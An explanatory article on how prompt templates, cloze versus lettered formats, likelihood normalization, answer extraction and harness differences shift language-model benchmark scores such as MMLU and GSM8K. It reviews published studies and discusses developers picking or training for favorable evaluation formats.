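# Matching prompt templates and answer formats to raise benchmark scores

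## What goes into a benchmark score besides the model?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the responses. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and researchers use them to compare models. A *benchmark suite* is a set of tests, called components, whose scores people report side by side or average. One widely used component is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

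Besides the model, a benchmark score depends on the *harness*, the software that turns each question into a prompt, runs the model, decides what in the output counts as the answer, and computes the score. For agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, the harness also supplies the tools and manages what text the model is given. The easiest way to see where points are gained or lost is to follow one question through this process.

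### From the dataset to the prompt

In an invented test item, the question is "What is the main cause of ocean tides?", the four options are wind, the pull of the Moon, rainfall and earthquakes, and the key marks the second as correct. The dataset holds only the question, the options and the key. To turn these into input for a model, the harness inserts them into a *prompt template*, text and layout that stay the same for every question in the test.

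One common layout hides the options. In this *cloze formulation* the model receives only the question, and the harness then scores each option's text as a possible continuation:

```
Question: What is the main cause of ocean tides?
Answer:
```

The *multiple-choice formulation* shows the options with letters, and the model must pick a letter:

```
Question: What is the main cause of ocean tides?
 A. wind
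 B. the pull of the Moon
 C. rainfall
 D. earthquakes
Answer:
```

Prompts with the same layout can still differ in small ways. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three implementations of MMLU. The original code starts with a line naming the subject, then gives the question without a label. HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, adds the prefix "Question:". The third, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, omits the subject line and puts "Choices:" above the options.

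Even a space in the prompt can affect the score. A model reads text in units called tokens, and most tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard proposed by the Allen Institute for AI, therefore puts a space before each option letter, so that the "B" in the list and the "B" after "Answer:" are the same token.

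Most harnesses can also place *few-shot examples*, which are solved questions, before the question the model has to answer. A five-shot version of the tide prompt would open with five other questions, each ending in a line such as "Answer: C". The examples show the model both the task and the expected form of the answer. Gu and colleagues picked five by hand for each test and balanced the answer letters to avoid sets with, say, four A's and one B.

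### Scoring by probability

Given a text, a language model returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Likelihood scoring* uses those probabilities directly and takes as the model's answer the option with the highest one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, spell out the procedure in EleutherAI's harness. The software appends an option *a* to the prompt *q*, runs the model, and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's *m* tokens:

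log P(a | q) = Σ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to m

Suppose that in the cloze version a model gives "wind" a probability of 0.02. It gives the five words of "the pull of the Moon" probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, which multiply to about 0.013. Wind wins, and the harness marks the item wrong. Yet this model may well have the fact. Its probability for the right idea is spread over "gravity", "the Moon", "lunar attraction" and a dozen other wordings, of which the dataset happens to contain one. Long options also suffer simply because each further token multiplies in another number below 1. Harnesses correct for this by normalizing, and the correction can flip the mark:

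| Rule | wind | the pull of the Moon | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −3.91 | −4.35 | wrong |
| Divided by number of tokens (1 and 5) | −3.91 | −0.87 | right |
| Divided by number of characters (4 and 20) | −0.98 | −0.22 | right |

A further rule divides the option's probability by the probability of the same words after a bare "Answer:", which helps when the right option is a phrase that is unlikely in any context. Gu and colleagues tried all four rules on 15 models and found that none was best on every test. For every model, dividing by the number of characters was best on one commonsense test and the "Answer:" correction was best on an elementary science test, so OLMES fixes a rule for each test separately. Under any normalization, the cloze formulation fails on options like "none of the above", which make no sense unless the model can see the other options.

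Lettered answers remove the length problem because each is a single token, but they require the model to connect each option's content with its label. A model that met few lettered quizzes in training may assign a probability of 0.27 to A and 0.25 to B, and lose a point that it would have earned in the normalized cloze version. Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on a set of easy science questions in cloze form and 26.5%, about chance, with letters. The skill can appear partway through training. Gu and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter model's lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until roughly 400 billion training tokens, then overtook its cloze score. For strong models, the lettered form gives the higher and more informative result. OLMES therefore scores every model both ways and keeps the better result, a rule that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical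 report on the institute's OLMo 2 models, also follows.

The score also depends on how the evaluation code determines which letter the model picked. In an example from Hugging Face, the model's most probable next token is the word "Zygote", but the correct letter is the most probable of the four answer letters. The original MMLU code compares only those four letters, so it marks the answer correct. HELM takes the most probable token overall as the model's answer, so it marks the answer wrong.

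### Scoring by reading a response

*Generative scoring* lets the model write a response and reads the answer out of the text. For many commercial models it is the only choice, because their interfaces do not give out the probabilities. A chat prompt for the tide question might run:

```
Answer the multiple-choice question below. You may reason first.
End with a line of the form "Answer: X", where X is A, B, C or D.
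```

What is the main cause of ocean tides?
A. wind
B. the pull of the Moon
C. rainfall
D. earthquakes
```

The harness now needs *answer extraction*, a set of rules that find the final answer in the response and put it into a standard form. Imagine a strict rule that looks for "Answer:", a space and a letter, and four responses that all settle on the Moon:

| How the response ends | What the rule finds | Mark |
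|---|---|---|
| `Answer: B` | B | right |
| `**Answer:** B` (bold type) | nothing | wrong |
| `So the Moon's pull causes the tides.` | nothing | wrong |
| The length limit cuts it off mid-argument | nothing | wrong |

These failures are all plausible. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, attributes mismatches between pattern-based and human grading to bold, italic and boxed answers. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) describes a released grader that accepts an answer only in the literal form "The answer is X.", and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) notes that a model may reach the correct items in its reasoning but leave them out of the final line. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 0.08% to 93.18% by changing only the length limit.

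Loosening the rule causes different errors. If the harness accepts the first capital letter that stands alone, then "Option A is tempting, since wind makes waves, but the answer is B" counts as A. A common compromise is to run a language model after the patterns. The pipeline in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five patterns in order, then has a small model read out the letter, and uses the patterns' result only when the small model gives none. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes asking the tested model to restate its final answer in an extra step. The failure rates in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) range from zero for some models to nearly every response for others.

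Evaluators disagree about whether to blame the harness or the model when an answer cannot be extracted. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts extraction failures as wrong answers, reasoning that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that formatting should be tested separately, and that a model should not lose points for knowledge because of a stray pair of asterisks. Either policy is defensible if the evaluator states it. However, readers cannot tell from a percentage alone which policy was used, and as Biderman and colleagues point out, nobody outside can separate compliance with the format from correctness without the extraction code or the raw outputs.

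### From marks to one number

Averaging is mostly harmless, but it also involves choices, such as how to treat responses that the extractor could not read. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports a cybersecurity test that leaves such responses out of the denominator. One model gave two readable answers in a thousand, both correct, so it scored 100%. Counting all thousand responses would have given it 0.2%.

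A benchmark score also depends on whether every question or every subject gets equal weight. Suppose a model answers 45 of 90 law questions and 9 of 10 mathematics questions correctly. Its average is 54% over questions and 70% over subjects. For MMLU, Biderman and colleagues argue that the average over questions is correct and that the choice shifts results by several points. Gu and colleagues average over subjects and find that the choice generally makes little difference. Both could be right about the models they looked at, since the gap depends on how unevenly a model performs across subjects.

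A suite score is usually the unweighted mean of its component scores, so in a suite of ten tests, a 10-point gain on one test raises the suite score by one point.

Readers often care more about how models rank than about their exact scores. *Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Full agreement gives 1, and no relation gives 0. Hugging Face ran eight models through HELM's version of MMLU and EleutherAI's early-2023 version. Of the 28 pairs, 3 changed order, giving a tau of about 0.79.

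### An accounting aid

It helps to have somewhere to book all these gains and losses. The following line is an aid to thinking, not an established law:

**score = ability + task familiarity + template match − answers lost in extraction**

*Ability* is what the test is meant to measure, such as knowing what causes tides. *Task familiarity* is how well training has prepared a model for a kind of task, such as lettered multiple choice, regardless of the template. *Template match* is how well a particular template suits a particular model, and it can be negative. The last term counts correct answers that the harness failed to parse.

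Now take two invented models that know exactly the same amount:

| Percentage points | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 60 | 60 |
| Task familiarity | +8 | +3 |
| Template match | +2 | 0 |
| Lost in extraction | −1 | −4 |
| **Score** | **69** | **59** |

A leaderboard would show P ten points ahead. A perfect extractor would bring the scores to 70 and 63, narrowing the gap to seven points, and a template that suited both models equally would narrow it by another two. The remaining five points come from what P practised in training, so fixing the prompt or the extractor would not remove them.

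Real scores do not divide this neatly, partly because the terms interact. Verma compared two ways of scoring MMLU on three models, found gaps of 56, 12.6 and 1.6 points, and warns against treating the gap as a constant to subtract. It is also impossible to observe ability on its own, because every test has some format. The line between ability and familiarity is partly a matter of judgement, since matching an idea to a lettered option is itself a skill, though a narrow one.

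### Who moves the other terms

Sometimes the evaluation setup changes a score without anyone intending it. The Hugging Face investigation began because the leaderboard showed LLaMA-65B about 15 points below its developers' published MMLU score. The developers had adapted the original MMLU code, while the leaderboard ran EleutherAI's version. Such arbitrary choices by evaluators affect how well a prompt matches the templates a model knows and how many correct answers are lost in extraction, and the effects differ between models. The choice between cloze and lettered answers also determines which format a model benefits from knowing.

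A developer can try several setups and publish the highest score. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) complained that model creators had reported MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, and cited a Google blog post on Gemini. Picking the best of many setups can only raise a model's score, while a random choice may raise or lower it. If rivals' scores come from a default setup, the comparison favors the developer's model. OLMES also keeps the better of two results, but it does so for every model.

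A developer can also leave the setup alone and change the model. Biderman and colleagues report that practitioners fine-tuned models (gave them additional training) to fit the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness. This is the crudest form of a much broader practice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) coined the term *training on the test task* for using knowledge of the evaluation tasks in training, without using the test items. Other examples are mixing question-and-answer templates into the early training data and choosing that data by how trial models do on benchmarks. They regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, though they argue that it distorts comparisons. It differs from *contamination*, in which the training data contains the test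 items or their answers, which researchers agree it should not.

*Format matching* here means that a developer either chooses the exact template, answer form and scoring rule that a benchmark uses, or trains the model for them. Choosing a favorable setup helps only until someone else runs the test in another harness, whereas the effects of training stay in the model's weights. Training can also increase familiarity and template match, and reduce the number of answers lost in extraction.

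Researchers have proposed varying the format at random, running every model through one standardized harness, and giving all models the same preparation before the test. All three are meant to make the comparison between P and Q fairer, but there is no reason to expect them to affect the same part of the ten-point gap.

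## How much does the prompt's wording and layout matter?

In the invented comparison above, two points of model P's lead came from a template that suited it. On real models, the measured effect of wording and layout ranges from a fraction of a point to most of the scale. Some of this disagreement arises because studies tested different models. Much of it arises because they reported different statistics, so the headline figures are not directly comparable.

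### Formats that mean the same thing

Much of the later work builds on Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, who measured changes that few readers would consider meaningful. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. Each format consists of fields, and a field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The rules can vary the separator, the capitals in the descriptor, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options, while the words stay the same. For the cloze version of the tide question, two equivalent formats might be:

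```
Question: What is the main cause of ocean tides?
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - What is the main cause of ocean tides? || ANSWER -
```

The authors took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and defined a model's *spread* on a task as its accuracy under the best format minus its accuracy under the worst:

spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D), over the formats p₁ to pₙ

With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points across several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. In one extreme case, a model sorting passages into four types of stereotype scored 4.3% with colons after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Guessing evenly among the four labels would give about 25%, so with the colons the model must have been systematically favoring wrong labels.

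Ten formats are a small sample of what the grammar can produce, but testing hundreds of formats on every question takes a lot of compute. The paper's search method, FormatSpread, keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws one value from each distribution, and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. It then updates that format's distribution with the results and repeats. Half the tests go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. For a task with 2,500 questions and 320 formats, the method can estimate the spread, the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats, to within two points after running 5% of the question-format combinations.

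Across 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. The abstract gives 76 points as the largest spread, for LLaMA-2-13B, but a later section reports 87.6 for LLaMA-2-70B. These are the extremes of a long search on the most sensitive task, so the medians are a better guide to a typical task, though they describe models from 2023.

A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Good formats were also hard to predict. After two small changes in a row to a format, accuracy had moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, the same share that shuffling the three scores at random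 would give. A developer looking for a favorable format would therefore have to try many, since improving one step by step is unlikely to work.

### Solved examples in the prompt

The LLaMA-2-70B results give little evidence that few-shot examples help the model get used to an odd format. A quarter of the tasks had a spread across formats of at least 29.2 points with one example and at least 31.0 with five, and the largest spread fell only from 87.6 to 84.1.

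Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that including examples in the prompt makes model rankings somewhat more stable. They compared the order of six open-weight models before and after altering the prompts, using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree fully. Adding quotation marks or newlines around the prompt gave correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 without examples and 0.73 with them. Even the mildest changes still reordered the models on about half of the tests, and padding cut scores by up to 27% when the prompt included examples.

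The choice and order of the examples can also affect a model's output. Sclar and colleagues cited Lu and colleagues (2022) as evidence of this, and kept both fixed to avoid confounding their results. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that GPT-3's few-shot performance varied drastically with the order of the examples, but gives no figures. It adds that later models may not need carefully crafted examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing and to the requested output format.

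Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that when they put three solved examples in the prompt, small models often spread some of their probability over the answer letters that appeared in those examples. The choice of examples could therefore matter, which is a good reason to balance the letters, as OLMES does.

### What a span of 74.7 points measures

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent average in *The Wording Effect*. They tested eight open-weight models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and the harder MATH-Hard. They rewrote the problem itself rather than the template around it, producing an average of about 20 versions per problem. Some versions were more polite or told as a story. Others renamed the people or objects, addressed a chef or a farmer, or reorganized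 the text.

In one study that reworded benchmark problems, best-case and worst-case accuracy differed by an average of 74.7 percentage points. In the best case, a problem counts as correct if the model solves the original or any of its rewordings. In the worst case, it counts only if the model solves all of them. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, 99.2% in the best case and 38.2% in the worst.

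No single phrasing produces either of the extreme scores. The span is the share of problems on which the model's answer changed between right and wrong at least once, and the changes can largely cancel out in the total. An invented model shows how far this can go. Suppose it has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 problems under any wording, independently each time, so that no wording is better than another:

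| Number of wordings | Standard deviation of the scores | Expected highest score minus lowest | Right under any wording minus right under all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 41 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 65 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 88 |

All figures are approximate and in percentage points. The standard deviation measures how far a typical wording's score is from the average, and testing more wordings only makes the estimate more precise. The difference between the highest and lowest scores, the spread that Sclar and colleagues report, grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain extremes. The last column grows much faster because a single failure among twenty wordings is enough for a problem to count as wrong in the worst case. A span of 88 points can therefore occur even when the benchmark score stays near 90% whichever wording the evaluator picks.

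The real data also show that testing more rewordings reveals more of the problems that change with wording. Thakur and colleagues tested roughly 13 rewordings per problem and found that 67% of problems changed at least once. A single rewording revealed 30% of those problems, and five revealed 74%.

Their finding that rewording mostly hurts strong models also needs careful interpretation, because a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points but can lose up to 95. Even the invented model above would show large losses and small gains for this reason.

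Still, the real changes are not all random, since largely the same rewordings did the most damage across models. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of the correct answers wrong, while adding whitespace did so for 11.7%. Rewriting the problem in the style of a program made 41.2% of correct answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers correct. At those rates, a model starting at 60% would lose about 25 points and regain 9, a net drop of 16.

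Some of that damage may come from faulty rewordings. Language models wrote the new versions, checked that the answer had not changed and marked the responses. The authors did no human validation. In the paper's example, Phi-4 fails a problem about the thickness of four books by replying that it lacks information. The paper prints a shortened version of the rewording that contains none of the measurements, although the full version may include them. When the authors used other models for the writing, checking and marking, the average span fell to between 60 and 62 points, but the tested models' ranking by fragility hardly changed.

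The span overstates what a developer could gain from format matching, because a developer chooses one template for the whole test and cannot pick the best wording for each problem. The relevant measure is the difference between templates' whole-test scores.

### Rigid scoring inflates the differences

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work comes from how evaluators mark the answers. They tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the way they asked for a response, but not the questions.

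The paper then compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the written response and decides whether it matches the correct answer. On the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method was likelihood scoring of the options. With that method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

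Rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings that different templates produced:

| Test | Likelihood scoring, four open models | LLM judge, same four | LLM judge, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison with the first, and it weakens the claim a little. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, four models of similar size still often changed rank when the judge scored them. The correlation is 0.90 only when the ranking includes the three commercial models, probably because they are easy to tell apart from the small ones.

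The experiment also cannot separate the effects of two changes it makes on these tests. The model writes a response instead of assigning probabilities, and a more flexible marker reads it. The result on MATH, a set of competition problems, suggests that the marker need not be a language model. The conventional method for MATH extracts the answer, simplifies it and checks for mathematical equivalence, and it produced rankings as stable (0.96) as the judge did.

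To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark responses to 50 questions per dataset under all 12 templates. The mark changed at least once for 27% of the questions. On ARC-Challenge, it changed for 14% of the questions with Gemma-2, whose overall accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point. By Thakur and colleagues' measure, those responses would have a span of about 14 points.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two studies, because individual answers can change while the total score barely moves, but it does not explain the whole difference between 27% and 74.7%. Thakur and colleagues also used an LLM judge, so rigid scoring does not explain their result. But they used more variants and rewrote the questions, which is a larger change than putting new instructions around the same question.

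Scoring remains a problem in newer work. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten small open models on five benchmarks under four prompts and found spreads from 0.8 to 91.6 points, with no reliable relation to model size. They took the first character of each response as the answer. The 91.6-point spread came from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, and part of it is probably an extraction failure, because a model trained to reason before it answers seldom starts with the answer.

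### Small effects can still change the ranking

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested prompt wording on a task without lettered answers in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They had 15 models from five families summarize 850 EU legal documents under three prompts: a generic instruction, the benchmark's usual prompt, and a specific one that asked for four named sections. The overall score, from 0 to 1, averaged two measures of similarity to a reference summary and one of factual correctness.

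The median model's scores differed by 0.034 between its best and worst prompt. The best and worst models were 0.242 apart, so the authors put the prompt effect at about 14% of the model effect. This understates the prompt effect, because it compares a range over three prompts with a range over 15 models, and ranges tend to grow with the number of cases. If scores followed a bell curve across both prompts and models, the standard deviations would be roughly 0.02 and 0.07, and the prompt effect would be closer to 29% of the model effect.

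Even so, models moved by up to seven places on the overall score. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.683, which for 15 models means about 17 of the 105 pairs changed order. Most of the movement was in the middle of the table, where many scores were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model past several others. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under all three prompts. Dalerci and colleagues therefore advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

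The prompts in this experiment were not paraphrases of each other. The specific prompt asked for the structure of the reference summaries and, as expected, produced the highest average score. But it raised scores fairly evenly, and a ranking changes only when a prompt helps some models more than others. A template effect of two points could easily reverse a one-point lead but would not overturn a ten-point lead such as P's.

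### Newer and larger models

Most of the large effects above come from small or older models. Romanou and colleagues included two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and asked every model for an answer letter. The table gives the drop in accuracy under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests without examples:

| Model | Typos and altered spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
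|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The second column, which covers extra spaces, quotation marks and newlines at the edges of the prompt, comes closest to measuring layout. The commercial models lost less than two points there, while the two Llama models lost 7 and 22. Typos hurt all four models by similar amounts, but a developer would not choose to put typos in a template. The authors conclude that frontier models remain about as sensitive as open ones, but in their results for layout alone, the commercial models were less sensitive than the Llama models.

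Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that the prompt had almost no effect on models that reason before answering. Eight such models answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions with an expert persona, and an instruction to give only the answer letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

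Scores that close to 100% leave little room to vary, but two small models that scored between 56% and 64% also stayed within 1.5 points. On a shorter test of 77 questions, one of these small models had scored between 53% and 70% depending on the prompt. That difference disappeared on the longer test, which suggests that prompt comparisons on small datasets can be misleading.

Reasoning alone may not account for this stability. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Ku also changed the instructions but not the questions, which again seems to be the milder test.

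Tests of frontier models from 2026 are hard to find and narrow. *CombEval* (2026) compares two wordings of counting problems. The share of problems that GPT-5.5 solved under both wordings was only 0.76% below its score on the original wording. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Gemini 3 Flash model were less consistent.

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tests how well Claude Opus 4.7 grades other models' work, so its results are not benchmark scores in the usual sense. Across five prompts, the model's agreement with human graders ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The authors call this stable because the confidence intervals overlap, but with 234 items the intervals are wide enough to hide a real difference. Neither test varies the template across a standard benchmark suite, so the size of the layout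 effect on the newest models is still largely unmeasured.

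## How much do scoring rules and the harness matter?

In 2023 Hugging Face ran eight open models through three implementations of MMLU, each with five solved examples in the prompt. The original code and HELM both look for an answer letter, and only HELM lets other words compete with it. EleutherAI's harness, in the version the leaderboard first used, compared whole answers, letter and text together, such as "B. the pull of the Moon". The scores, in percent, were:

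| Model | Four letters (original) | Any token (HELM) | Whole answer (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Scores under the two letter rules never differed by more than 2.4 points, presumably because models that had seen five examples ending in a letter seldom preferred some other word. The whole-answer rule changed scores much more. It produced the LLaMA-65B shortfall that prompted the investigation, but it raised the three weakest models by 6 to 10 points. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points to 19, and Falcon-40B rose from third under either letter rule to first.

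One likely reason is that scoring the whole answer brings back the length problem that letters avoid. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.45 and A 0.30 on the tide question, then copies each word of the option from the prompt with a probability of 0.85. "B. the pull of the Moon" ends up with 0.45 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.20, and "A. wind" with 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26. The answer is marked wrong even though the right letter had the higher probability, unless the software divides the log-probability by length. Scoring the text may help a model that cannot use the letters, which would explain the gains at the bottom of the table. However, EleutherAI's prompt also differed a little from the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring.

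Hugging Face considered choosing the implementation with the highest average score, reasoning that it would bring out the most ability, and said this was the original code. In Hugging Face's own figures, however, HELM is slightly ahead, 42.6% to 42.3%. Hugging Face also raised a better objection to this approach, that limiting the choice to four letters may help weak models too much. Meanwhile, contributors rewrote EleutherAI's version to match the original, so scores from different releases of the same harness may not be comparable.

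### One set of answers, three scores

Verma isolated the extraction step by generating the answers only once. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answered the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, and Verma then applied three extraction rules to the saved text:

| Rule | Correct | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% | none recorded |
| Number after a "####" marker | 1,159 | 87.87% | misses a final value given elsewhere |
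| Phrase such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign, then the last number | 720 | 54.59% | picks up intermediate arithmetic |

The loosest rule caused the most scoring errors because it had more ways of finding an answer than the strict one, and many of them matched a line of working instead of the final answer. Taking the last number happened to work on this model's responses, but it would fail on a response that ended "18, which is 6 more than last week".

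Elsewhere in the book, Verma gives a "strict" accuracy of 92.04% for the same model, test and length limit, which is higher than any of the three scores above. The prompt or the scoring rule presumably differed between the two runs. A label such as "strict" is evidently too vague to identify an extractor.

Some benchmarks do not specify an official scoring rule. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models, examined RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The benchmark's software computes three scores from the same responses, and the release does not say which is official. Exact match requires the response to be only the correct letter, while prefix match only requires it to begin with that letter. Primus-Merged, a small model specialized in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% on exact match and 80.0% on prefix match because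 it gave the letter and then kept writing. The benchmark developers' own model scored 10.8% and 86.0%, respectively. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% on both.

A developer could therefore report the prefix score without breaking the benchmark's rules. This would raise Llama-3.3's score by 24.5 points over exact match but leave GPT-5.4's unchanged.

### Reading the letter in the wrong place

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a university-level mathematics test, recommends likelihood scoring because it needs no parser and gives the same result every time. These are real advantages, but a harness can still lose answers without a parser.

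Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt | Examples | How the harness gets the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 0 | reads the written response | 77.2% |
| Chat template | 5 | reads the written response | 75.2% |
| Plain text | 5 | compares the probabilities of the options | 75.8% |
| Chat template | not stated | compares the letters at the first position | 21.1% |

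The last setup combines two parts that work separately. With invented probabilities for the tide question, it can fail like this:

1. The harness wraps the question in the model's chat template. This adds a marker before the question to open the user's turn and another after it to open the model's turn.
2. The harness runs the model once and reads the probabilities for the very next token.
3. A chat model often begins with a word such as "The", or with a marker that opens its reasoning. These beginnings take up 99.9% of the probability.
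4. The harness ignores them and compares what is left for the letters: 0.0004 for A, 0.0001 for B, 0.0002 for C and 0.0001 for D. It records A.
5. If the model had kept writing, it would have reached "The answer is" and given B a probability of 0.97. The harness never looks at that position.

The plain-text prompt ends in "Answer:" after five solved examples, so a letter naturally comes next and the same kind of comparison works.

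Random guessing on 1,000 questions would score 21.1% or lower only about once in 450 attempts, so the leftover probabilities probably favored certain letters regardless of the question. The other three scores are within two points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so there is little sign that the sound methods produced different results for this model.

The smaller gaps on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B come from the same mismatched setup. They may be smaller because these models tend to start their responses with the letter, but Verma did not test that explanation.

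Likelihood scoring also includes methods that never show the model a question or a list of options. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned each question and option into a statement, along the lines of "The main cause of ocean tides is wind", and ranked the statements by probability. Across 95 models and ten datasets, the results diverged systematically from those of ordinary prompting, and Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different aspects of a model's behavior.

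### Gaps in opposite directions

If likelihood scoring always gave, say, five points more than written answers, readers could subtract five and move on. The cybersecurity audit compared the two methods on eight open-weight models. Five of them show why this would not work (scores in percent):

| Model | RedSage-Bench, written | RedSage-Bench, likelihood | MMLU-CS, written | MMLU-CS, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
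| Gemma-4 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 59 | 66 |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 57 | 80 |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 78 | 82 |
| Primus-Merged | 79.0 | 73.8 | 66 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5 | 26.7 | 36 | 49 |

On RedSage-Bench, the scoring method changes which of two models ranks higher. Qwen3.6 leads Gemma-4 by 40 points on written answers but trails it by 27 on likelihood. Switching from written to likelihood scoring raises Gemma-4's score by 40.9 points, almost doubling it, and lowers Qwen3.6's by 26.7 points, or a third. Because the ranking reverses, no formula that keeps higher scores higher can convert written scores into likelihood scores for both models. Adding the same number to both written scores, for example, would leave at least one model's score wrong by 33.8 points or more.

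A separate correction for each model would also fail, because the effect of the scoring method on a single model can reverse between benchmarks. Qwen3.6 scores higher with likelihood scoring on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 security questions from MMLU, but lower with it on RedSage-Bench.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* concludes that neither method is preferable in general because each measures a different interaction between model and evaluator. But some of these scores seem less valid than that implies. The audit also reran the models in a common harness with repaired prompts and settings, using a language model to read the responses. Gemma-4 then averaged 86.9% on written answers across the five RedSage-Bench tasks, almost exactly its likelihood score, and Qwen3.6 averaged 87.3%. The original setup had evidently lost nearly half of Gemma-4's correct answers. For Qwen3.6, the likelihood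 score is the outlier, perhaps because the harness read the answer letter before the model had reasoned.

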